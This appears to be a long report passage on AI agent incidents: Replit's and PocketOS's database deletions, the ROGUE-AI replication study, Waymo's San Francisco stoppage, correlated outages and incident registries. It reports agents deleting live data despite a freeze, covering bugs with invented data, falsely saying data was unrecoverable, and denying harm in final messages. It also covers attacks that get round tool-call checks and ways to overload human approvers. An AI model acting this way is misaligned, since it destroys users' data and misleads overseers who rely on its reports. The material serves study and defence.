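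McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that long-established security practices still determine how such incidents turn out. This applies more to how the intrusion spread than to how it began. Hugging Face could not have installed a fix for flaws that nobody had reported, so good practice might not have kept the agents out of the first server. But with least privilege and better separation between systems, the agents would have found far less to use there. For example, programs on Hugging Face's servers could request cloud credentials from an internal service, which the company blocked only after the attack.

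## Damage without an attacker: the deleted database at Replit

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have erased data there but did not. A year earlier, in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database without any attacker involved. The customer was SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he could not get the data back.

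Replit's agent builds software from plain-language descriptions, a practice called "vibe coding", so its users don't need to know how to program. Lemkin had spent nine days using it to build an app for SaaStr's community. According to SaaStr, the app's database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

### A freeze written in the prompt

Lemkin complained that, before the deletion, the agent had spent a day covering up bugs with invented data and false reports, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction in force when the agent deleted the data: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven such warnings in capital letters. The Register took the same number from a video in which Lemkin also discussed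 4,000 fictional people the agent had created, so the warnings may not all have concerned the freeze.

The freeze existed only as text in the prompt. The agent could still change the database, and no other software blocked its commands during the freeze. Bytebase, which makes software for managing database changes, calls a rule in a prompt "a request, not a lock". Telling the refund agent to stay under £100 has the same weakness, although nobody at Replit was trying to get round the rule.

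Programmers normally separate a *production database*, which holds the live data, from a development database, whose contents are expendable. Lemkin had not realised that Replit apps at the time used a single database for both. The agent was therefore experimenting on the live data.

The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so the immediate cause is uncertain. When he asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had seen empty results from the database, "panicked" and run commands without permission. A language model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, so this one may not describe what happened. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database.

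The Stack also doubted that "production" was the right word for a project Lemkin had built so quickly as a trial. SaaStr's account mentions no interruption to its events or community. The incident is therefore better evidence of what such an agent can do than of harm to an organisation's operations.

### Getting the data back

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit could not roll a database back. But according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, Replit automatically saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of a project and its connected databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and reported on 19 July, the day after he posted about the deletion, that it had worked.

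The Stack found that Replit had already publicly documented that a rollback would undo database changes. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's answer. A user who believed that answer might have given up on data they could have restored in minutes.

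A rollback also discards everything changed since the checkpoint. That may be acceptable for an app still being built, but if the kitchenware shop rolled its database back to nine in the morning, it would lose the orders customers had placed since then.

A backup also has to be somewhere the agent cannot delete it. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The same command deleted the backups stored with the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that this caused a 30-hour outage, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also describes disruption for PocketOS's customers. Unlike the Replit deletion, this one clearly affected a business's operations.

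PocketOS did have a separate test environment, where the agent was working on a routine task. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the founder said the agent used a token with full administrative rights at the company's cloud provider. A separate environment offers little protection if the agent can find a credential that works outside it.

### What Replit changed

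Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically. It also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze while the agent was working. Lemkin had posted on 20 July that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service, and he said the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted.

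According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it only through a read-only copy. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit applies any changes in the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, to the production database. It first flags changes that could remove data and asks the user to approve them. A user can therefore still lose data by approving the wrong change, but the agent can no longer delete the live records by itself.

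This protection covers the production database that Replit manages. If a user has connected the app to another database, the credential the user supplied determines what the agent can do there.

### Testing what caused an incident

News reports usually describe an agent's mistake without establishing its cause. The agent might have been careless, misunderstood the task or had too much access, and each problem needs a different remedy. Catalogues such as the Agent Incident Registry classify these reports but do not test them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a November 2026 paper by researchers at Texas A&M University, describes a system called ROGUE-AI that tests such reports.

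ROGUE-AI treats an incident report as a claim that a particular hazard caused the harm. It rebuilds the incident offline with invented data, then makes a *matched control*, a copy that lacks only that hazard. Agents attempt the same task in both versions, and ordinary software checks whether the harm occurred.

In the Replit rebuild, the agent's instructions include a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives is broken. According to the project's notes, testing and production share a database. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair deletes 1,206 production records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database.

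The *harm rate* is the share of completed sessions that end in harm. To measure the effect of the hazard, the researchers subtract one harm rate from the other:

`effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it`

The agents wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, a difference of about 50 percentage points. Because the researchers added or removed the shared database themselves and kept the task the same, they can attribute the difference to it.

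The zero was almost guaranteed, because the researchers design each control so that even a reckless agent cannot cause the reported harm. The test is therefore more informative about how often an agent makes the mistake when it can. It also supports Replit's decision to separate the databases, which protects the data however the agent behaves.

The five models behind the "about half" figure also differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in six sessions, or in 60 more when the researchers repeated the test. GPT-5.6-sol wiped nothing in three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three, so most of the wipes must have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers also ran the test in two commercial coding products, OpenAI's Codex CLI (using GPT-5.6-sol) and Anthropic's Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6). Neither wiped anything in three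 sessions, and both models asked for permission because of the freeze.

The rebuild may differ from the original incident, since Lemkin's agent described running database commands, not tests. Tests are still a plausible cause, because The Register reports that Lemkin later found Replit could not guarantee that running a test wouldn't delete a database.

### Results from 108 rebuilds

The researchers collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They checked the records against more detailed sources, corrected 76, and found two that the sources contradicted. One involved a headline claim that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

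They then made 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of control sessions. These rates do not measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because every rebuild contains a hazard that had already led to a reported incident.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 rebuilds, counting a rebuild if at least one session ended in harm. The five models did this in only 57 rebuilds, or 53%. The researchers then tried older or weaker models on the other 51 and reproduced the harm in 23 of them. Another 16 ended in harm after changes such as giving the agent more time or adding a missing product detail. The 89% therefore shows that most of the reported harms are plausible, but not that current models would repeat them all.

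Newer models may do better. On the 63 rebuilds that Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. The study did not include the strongest models in the PromptArmor results, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

AI agents also rebuilt the incidents, so the researchers had a model from a different company review each rebuild. To test the process, they had another AI agent rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were almost the same, at 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33. But in five of the 11 incidents, the harm recurred in one version and not the other, so the results matched little more often than they would by chance. The totals are therefore more reliable than the result for any single incident, including Replit's.

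### Most reported harm had no attacker

Of the 199 incidents that qualified for rebuilding, 72 had caused real-world harm, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Only two of the 72 were prompt injections. The most common harm was data loss, in 32 cases. Typically the agent had acted on the wrong target, such as the live database, or had taken a drastic step that an organisation would normally require someone to approve.

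Another 89 incidents were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and 76 of those were prompt injections. Security researchers have therefore concentrated on a kind of attack that accounts for very little of the known harm so far. Differences in reporting may explain part of this gap. An owner notices a missing database immediately and may complain publicly, but a company may never discover that an email made its assistant leak a file. The catalogue's compilers acknowledge that it favours incidents people write about.

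The catalogue has 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026. Over the same periods, the number with an attacker grew only from 50 to 59. The difference in growth could reflect wider use of agents, more interest from journalists or both.

Defences against prompt injection look for instructions from outsiders, and these incidents contain none. All five models had higher rates of harm in rebuilds without an attacker than in those where the danger came from an outsider's instructions. The gap was large for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (26% versus 0%) but very small for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (29% versus 28%).

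Other kinds of attack were more successful. When a user had installed a malicious tool or package, the models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions. Across all kinds of attack, three of the five models did more harm with an attacker than without one. Accidents are a large gap in current defences, but the study doesn't show that they are more dangerous than attacks in general.

The injection results also come mostly from replaying known attacks. Twelve recreations of published exploits, including EchoLeak, caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. A determined attacker would write new attacks, as did the competitors who succeeded against all 13 models.

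### Warning the agent

To find out why agents cause harm, the researchers took the rebuilds each model failed most often and changed one thing at a time. Without any change, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions.

The most useful addition was a warning after each tool result that named both the hazard and its consequence. In the Replit rebuild, the warning was that the tests would drop the production database. With such warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. The other models improved less, with harm rates of up to 62%. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left the rates at 83% to 98%, so the improvement did not come from extra text alone. A note that named the hazard but not its consequence left them at 58% to 82%.

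Repeating the user's rule did much less, leaving harm at 67% to 80%. This fits Lemkin's experience of writing his instructions in capital letters. An agent can also lose a rule altogether. One assistant in the catalogue was told only to suggest which emails to delete. It dropped that instruction when it shortened its record of a long conversation, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

Rules also failed when the researchers recreated the first stage of the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents with impossible tasks started using a shared message board. The researchers told a group of agents not to message one another, but 39 of the 50 that could not finish their task posted on the board anyway.

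The main weakness of warnings is that someone has to know about the hazard to write one. Lemkin didn't know about the shared database, so he could not have warned his agent about it. Replit could have, for example by having its software check which database a command would affect and add the warning automatically. Even with a warning, some models would have gone ahead. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the hazard and acted anyway in 22 of the 49 harmful sessions the researchers examined closely.

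### Asking the user first

The researchers also tested defences suggested by the incident reports or by the companies' own fixes. Where there was an attacker, the researchers sometimes changed the attack to get round the defence. The table shows the total results for all five models.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | After the attack changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the model, labels on outside text or a second model as a monitor | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
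| Checks on tool calls, such as spending caps and lists of allowed actions | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 (0%) | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by the user | 0 of 135 (0%) | Not tested |

Each row covers a different set of incidents, so small differences between rows mean little. Checks on tool calls often failed after the change because they matched the form of an action. For example, one check searched outgoing messages for account balances, and the attacker got around it by asking for the balances as an attachment.

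Confirmation prevented all the harm, but the "user" was a program that approved only what the task required and, unlike the clerk with 72 seconds per refund, never got tired. A real user may also not know what they are approving. If Lemkin's agent had asked to run the tests, he might well have agreed, since running tests sounds harmless. He would have needed to know that the tests would delete the live records, so confirmation works best when it includes a hazard warning.

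Confirmation can also reduce the share of tasks a model completes. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without it, although the two sets of tasks were not the same.

### The same access in an attacker's hands

An accident like Replit's shows what an attacker could do by taking control of the same agent. If the agent had read a web page with hidden instructions to empty the database, it could have followed them with the access it already had. The attacker who tampered with Amazon Q tried to use a coding agent this way. At PocketOS, anyone who controlled the agent could have used its token to delete the database and the backups.

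An attack could be worse than an accident because the attacker chooses the target and the timing. An agent working on the kitchenware shop's website might delete the orders table by mistake on a quiet day. An attacker could wait until the week before Christmas and have the agent delete the backups before the table.

Restricting the agent's credentials and keeping backups it cannot delete help against both accidents and attacks. If the website agent can only reach a test database, neither a mistake nor a hidden instruction can make it delete real orders. Hazard warnings are less dependable against an attacker. The researchers tested them mostly on accidents, and an attacker who can put text in the prompt could write that the warning is out of date.

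The study found that tying a user's approval to a tool's fingerprint protects against tampering much better than tying it to the tool's name. In one reconstruction, an attacker changed a tool after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to any tool with the same name, and in none of 16 when it applied only to a fingerprint of the tool's description, which the software checked before each use. Lock files protect packages in much the same way.

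After a deletion, the organisation needs to find out whether it was a mistake or an attack, and it cannot rely on the agent's explanation. In the ROGUE-AI tests, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. An attacker could also instruct the agent to call the deletion an accident. The shop would need a log of everything the agent had read and every command it had run, kept where the agent could not change it. If the log showed that the agent had read an instruction in a customer's email just before deleting the orders, the shop would know to search the rest of its inbox for the same instruction before restoring the database and restarting the agent.

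## Many AI systems stopped at once: the San Francisco robotaxi stoppage

In the ROGUE-AI tests, asking the user for confirmation prevented all the harm, but the "user" was a program that was always available to answer. On 20 December 2025, the people who had to confirm decisions for a fleet of driverless taxis in San Francisco fell behind. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. Some taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at junctions where the lights were out to wait for an answer. Stopped Waymo cars blocked buses, fire crews and an ambulance that evening.

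### How a cautious rule stopped the cars

Waymo's self-driving cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker does not drive the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff answer specific questions, and the car's software can reject their advice. But once a car has asked for confirmation at a dark light, it waits for a reply.

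Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts. On 20 December its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests for confirmation arrived close together, which created a backlog.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, and the company says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo did not explain why this happened five hours into the power cut, but night was falling at about that time. At about 5:55 PM, the company suspended its taxi service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to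 their depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that, by the regulator's definition, a car could not end without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of cars that were in the area. Waymo says heavy traffic and other ordinary causes account for some of the stops, so the number of cars that were waiting at dark traffic lights is unknown.

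After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more. The company declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

### How fast a backlog grows

A moderate increase in requests can overwhelm a group of remote workers who had been coping. The numbers in the following example are invented. Waymo has not published its request rates, and none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often remote staff help their cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

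Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary evening 12 arrive each minute, and cars rarely wait. Then the lights go out and 30 arrive each minute:

`backlog growth = 30 requests − 20 answers = 10 a minute`

| Minutes since the lights went out | Requests received | Requests answered | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
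|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 600 | 400 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 900 | 600 | 300 | 15 minutes |

If requests fall back to 12 a minute after half an hour, the staff can reduce the backlog by only eight requests a minute, so clearing it takes another 38 minutes. A smaller power cut that produced 18 requests a minute would have caused little trouble, and so would have given little warning that a larger one could create such a backlog.

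The example leaves out some complications. A waiting car doesn't send new requests about the next junction, so the backlog would grow more slowly as more of the fleet stopped. But a stopped car also holds up traffic, and robotaxis stuck behind it may ask for help too.

Averages also make this kind of overload hard to see. If Waymo's cars had crossed those 7,000 dark signals at an even rate between noon and 11 PM, they would have crossed about 11 a minute. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time. They could probably have handled 11 requests a minute alongside their other work, but the company needed enough capacity for the busiest hour.

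### What the stopped cars held up

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. Stopped Waymos blocked public transit vehicles in seven of the incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The filing reports no injuries from the delays.

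Firefighters also had to move a Waymo that was in the way at the burning substation. The first crew arrived there at 2:20 PM, well before the surge in Waymo's timeline. That car may have stopped for some other reason, but the fire service's problems with the fleet evidently began before 5 PM.

The hotline that police, fire crews and dispatchers use to have a Waymo car moved was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. They had little time to spare because they were also receiving about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis. At 5:46 PM, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the car blocking the fire crew, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

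Reports of stopped cars peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension prevented new trips, but cars already on the road still had to find somewhere to park or return to base through the same dark streets. Switching off a refund agent takes effect immediately, whereas an organisation that shuts down machines in public places also has to move them out of the way.

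SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It also believes the city's records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark part of a city as blacked out, which gives its cars more information so they request fewer confirmations. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights, so staff can react sooner. In the example above, cutting requests by two-thirds would bring them down to ten a minute, which the ten workers could easily answer. Doubling the staff would also prevent the backlog, but the extra people would have little to do on most days.

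At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for large incidents but gave no numbers. It would not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" messages, which warn companies about emergency scenes. A state law required robotaxi companies to have, by 1 July, a line on which first responders could reach a person within 30 seconds.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have cleared the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check. That would remove the queue, but a car that misjudged a dark junction could crash instead of causing a delay. Marking the blackout is a compromise, because cars can still request a check when they are unsure for other reasons.

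The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that expand with the fleet, and exercises to test them. It also wants data on where cars stop and for how long, which Waymo treats as confidential. KQED reported that Waymo cars were involved in another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, and that a city supervisor asked the company to explain it. The July breakdown alone doesn't prove that the December fixes failed, since cars can stall for many reasons.

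### Causing the same overload on purpose

Nobody attacked Waymo on 20 December. The stoppage did not start at any of the five places where an attacker can reach an AI system, and the cars' software followed its rules. To get the same result, an attacker would have to make many cars uncertain at about the same time and keep causing requests for help faster than staff could answer them. In the example, staff can handle eight more requests a minute than usual, so the attacker would have to cause more than eight extra requests a minute.

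An attacker could put out the traffic lights by attacking the power grid or the computers that control the signals. This would be difficult, and it would disrupt traffic even in a city without robotaxis. A cruder method would be to put confusing obstacles on many streets at once, which needs accomplices but no technical skill. The attacker could also cut the network connection of the staff who answer requests, or flood their hotline with calls, so that ordinary requests go unanswered. Any of these attacks would be easier during a real power cut, when the staff have no spare capacity.

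The same weakness exists wherever people must approve an AI system's actions. Suppose the kitchenware shop requires a clerk to approve every refund, and someone sends 5,000 plausible complaints about broken kettles. A clerk who can check 400 a day would need more than 12 days to review them, delaying refunds for real customers. The shop may be tempted to approve the whole batch, which would remove the protection against improper refunds. Limiting requests per sender and checking order numbers before complaints reach the clerk would help.

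The consequences also depend on what the system does while it waits. Delaying a refund by a day does little harm, but a taxi stopped in a junction blocks traffic. Stopping is often the safest option for a single car that cannot determine how to proceed, but it becomes dangerous when dozens of cars stop on routes that ambulances need.

### Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan

A comparable stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 PM that driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, part of the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, 2026). Police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure.

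Neither Baidu nor the government has published the cause. The cars may have lost a service they all relied on, or a software fault may have affected all of them at once. Without more information, outsiders can't tell whether an attacker caused the stoppage or could repeat it.

The stoppage also affected companies whose cars had kept running. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that the authorities suspended new robotaxi permits in April and ordered a safety review of the whole industry. They finished the review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits. Hundreds of robotaxis came off Wuhan's streets during the review. A company planning for failures may therefore have to consider its competitors' failures too.

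### When many organisations share a supplier

The San Francisco and Wuhan stoppages each involved one company's fleet, but a stoppage can also affect many organisations if they rely on the same supplier. When many systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or weakness, engineers call it a *correlated failure*.

Suppose 100 shops each run an AI agent from a different provider, and each provider fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. On about one day in ten, at least one shop loses its agent, but all 100 will practically never lose theirs on the same day. If all 100 use the same provider, each shop still loses its agent on one day in 1,000, but they all stop on the same day. Customers then cannot go to a competitor, and there are too few temporary clerks to cover every shop.

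Attackers have already caused a failure of this kind in cloud computing. In early March 2026, during the war in the Middle East, Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), AWS said that two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that the damage impaired services used by businesses, financial institutions and government bodies.

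Cloud companies divide each region into several zones with separate data centres, so that one can take over if another fails. Many customers' backup plans rely on this. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so those plans failed. On 30 April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months, and its status page listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

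These were physical attacks on data centres, and the best-documented outages affected banking, delivery and payment apps. But an AI agent that ran only in those data centres would also have stopped, however well its owner had protected it against prompt injection.

An ordinary fault can cause even wider disruption. On 11 November 2026, a worldwide Microsoft outage interrupted Outlook, Teams and the Copilot assistant. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced the outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Microsoft said that AI did not cause the outage and that it had no evidence of a cyberattack.

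Copilot failed at the same time as the programs people would have used to do its work by hand. Employees who could no longer get email summaries could not read the emails either. A fallback that depends on the same supplier may therefore be unavailable when the organisation needs it.

Several other outages followed within a week. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November. On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, and the next day an internal update at Apple interrupted its App Store and other services. The American government said there was no indication that the outages were connected or malicious. They illustrate how widely one fault can spread, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024, but are not evidence of attacks on AI. AI played an indirect part in at least one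 case. The director of national intelligence said an outage at the National Security Agency followed urgent repairs to flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language.

### Is a second supplier enough?

The obvious precaution is to have another supplier ready, though a second location with the same supplier can be enough when the damage is local, as it was in the Gulf. The news outlet EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, the food delivery company Talabat and several financial apps returned after disruptions as services moved to Amazon data centres in other parts of the world. EnterpriseAM moved its own website too, but had to restore missing data by hand from local copies. The app and contact centre of the bank ADCB were still down at that point.

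Switching AI models can be harder than moving a website, because two models may respond differently to the same prompt. The kitchenware shop wrote its refund rules for one model and corrected them over months. A second model might read "damaged on arrival" more generously, or fill in a tool's inputs in a format the shop's software doesn't accept. A gateway such as LiteLLM can translate requests between providers, but it can't make the models reach the same decisions.

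The shop would therefore need to run the second model on several hundred old emails, compare its decisions with the correct ones and adjust the prompt. It would have to repeat this whenever it changed its rules or either provider changed its model. It would also need a working account and credential with the second provider, a usage allowance large enough for a full day's email, and somebody who knows when to switch and is allowed to.

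Even a well-tested second supplier may fail at the same time as the first. If two providers are each unavailable for one hour in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will be down together for about one hour in a million. But if both rent machines in the same data centre, a single fire can stop them both. A large outage at one provider also sends its customers to the others, which may not have the capacity to serve them, much as the surge of requests overwhelmed Waymo's staff. A second model may also share the first one's weaknesses, since Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that succeed against one model often work on others.

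### Keeping the ability to work by hand

Fallbacks matter most in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and chemical plants. In December 2025, American and Australian cyber security agencies, with partners in several other countries, published joint guidance on using AI in these systems. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to design systems so that the plant can keep running safely if the AI fails. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills needed to run the plant by hand. The research firm Gartner has forecast that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a major country. A working manual fallback would limit the damage from that kind of failure too.

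Suppose a water company uses AI to set the speed of 60 pumps. If the AI stops, a simple controller at each pump can hold the last safe speed while an operator takes over. The operator needs gauges that work without the AI and regular practice setting pump speeds manually. In an attack on integrity, the last speed the AI set might not be safe, so each controller would also need its own fixed limits that the AI cannot change.

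Waymo's cars have no driver to take over, so someone has to get to each car through the same traffic to drive it by hand. The water company could have a similar problem if its pumps are spread across a county and it has kept only four trained operators. A drill where staff take over one pump would not reveal this, so the company should also practise losing the AI at all 60 pumps at once.

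## What incident records and surveys can show

EchoLeak, the Replit deletion and the San Francisco stoppage show what can go wrong with AI systems, but not how often it does. People who forecast a large incident judge frequency mostly from catalogues of reported incidents and surveys of what organisations have experienced.

### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates before merging duplicates.

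Every record needed a source page that the compilers could open and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked all 487 records. Because the second could see the labels, the check could catch mistakes but doesn't show whether two people working separately would have agreed. A quotation also proves only that a source made a claim, which could still be false.

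The registry separates *realised harm*, which a real party suffered, from harm that someone only showed to be possible. The Replit deletion is realised harm because a customer's data disappeared, while EchoLeak is not because it has no documented victim.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) |
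| Responsible disclosure (a flaw or threat made public through its vendor or finder) | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All records | 487 | 184 (38%) |

A demonstration counts as harmful only if it affects someone outside the experiment. In one of the three cases, the attack code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

Most failed attacks probably go unnoticed, and the ones people notice are less likely to be worth publishing, so the 84% is not the share of all attacks that succeed. Accident records have the same bias, since an agent that almost deletes a database rarely makes the news.

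The AI system was the target in 69 records, and 29 of those (42%) involved realised harm. The 69 records do not cover all attacks on AI, because Kumar and colleagues put cases where an attacker tricks an agent into sending out a file in a larger group of 380 records in which the agent acted. They also marked the AI's role as debatable in 113 records, so the boundary between the groups is uncertain.

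Whether accidents or attacks account for more of the known harm depends on the catalogue. In ROGUE-AI's incident set, 62 of 72 harmful incidents involved no attacker, compared with 87 of 184 in the registry. The registry's share falls to 34 of 81 among records in which a generative AI agent took the action. ROGUE-AI included only incidents that qualified for rebuilding, which may explain the difference.

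### Why 38% is not the risk of running an agent

Harm appears in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, but this is not the chance that an organisation with an AI agent will be harmed. An invented example shows why.

Suppose 10,000 online shops run refund agents for a year, and at 20 of them the agent refunds the wrong people. Five of those shops say so publicly and 15 keep quiet. In the same year, researchers publish eight attacks on refund agents that harm nobody. A catalogue of public reports would have 13 records, five of them harmful:

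`harmful share of the records = 5 ÷ 13 = 38%`

`share of shops harmed = 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2%`

The catalogue would be the same if only 100 shops had been running agents, but the risk would be 20%. If the researchers had published 95 attacks instead of eight, the harmful share of the records would fall to 5%, but no shop would be safer.

For the events in the registry, nobody knows how many agents were running in total, including those that caused no trouble. Kumar and colleagues say their counts cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail.

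The real data are just as sensitive to who publishes. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved realised harm. One security research site, Embrace The Red, was the first source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved realised harm. The share rises to 31% without those 75 records, and to 40% without records from the ten largest sources.

Comparing levels of autonomy is even more misleading, because 76 of the 83 records for assistants are disclosures or research demonstrations, which seldom harm anyone. Across the same 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of those for assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous agents. Among only attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary, harm occurred in 6 of 7 assistant records and 30 of 33 fully autonomous ones. These figures are therefore not good evidence that an agent acting alone can do more damage, though there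 are other good reasons to think so.

A campaign also gets only one record however many victims it has, so an attack like the one on LiteLLM in March, with 119,000 downloads, would count the same as one deleted database.

The registry also has little information on what agents were allowed to do and what limited the damage. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show how any safeguards performed, and the compilers could not establish the agent's level of tool access for any record. The registry is therefore little help in deciding which defences work.

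The registry is more useful for checking whether safety tests cover the failures that occur. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompt injection tests. Every test involves an attacker, and the tests cover three of the registry's 12 kinds of system. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database by mistake, as happened in several of the registry's 92 failures without an attacker. The compilers' employer, Anaconda, sells agent-security products and so has an interest in showing such gaps, but readers can easily confirm this one from the tests themselves.

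### Broader catalogues

Older catalogues cover AI of all kinds. The AI Incident Database groups public reports by the incident they describe. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles and covers both incidents and *hazards*, which are events that could have led to harm. The catalogues' counts are not independent. For example, MIT's AI Incident Tracker relabels records from the AI Incident Database, so agreement between those two adds little evidence.

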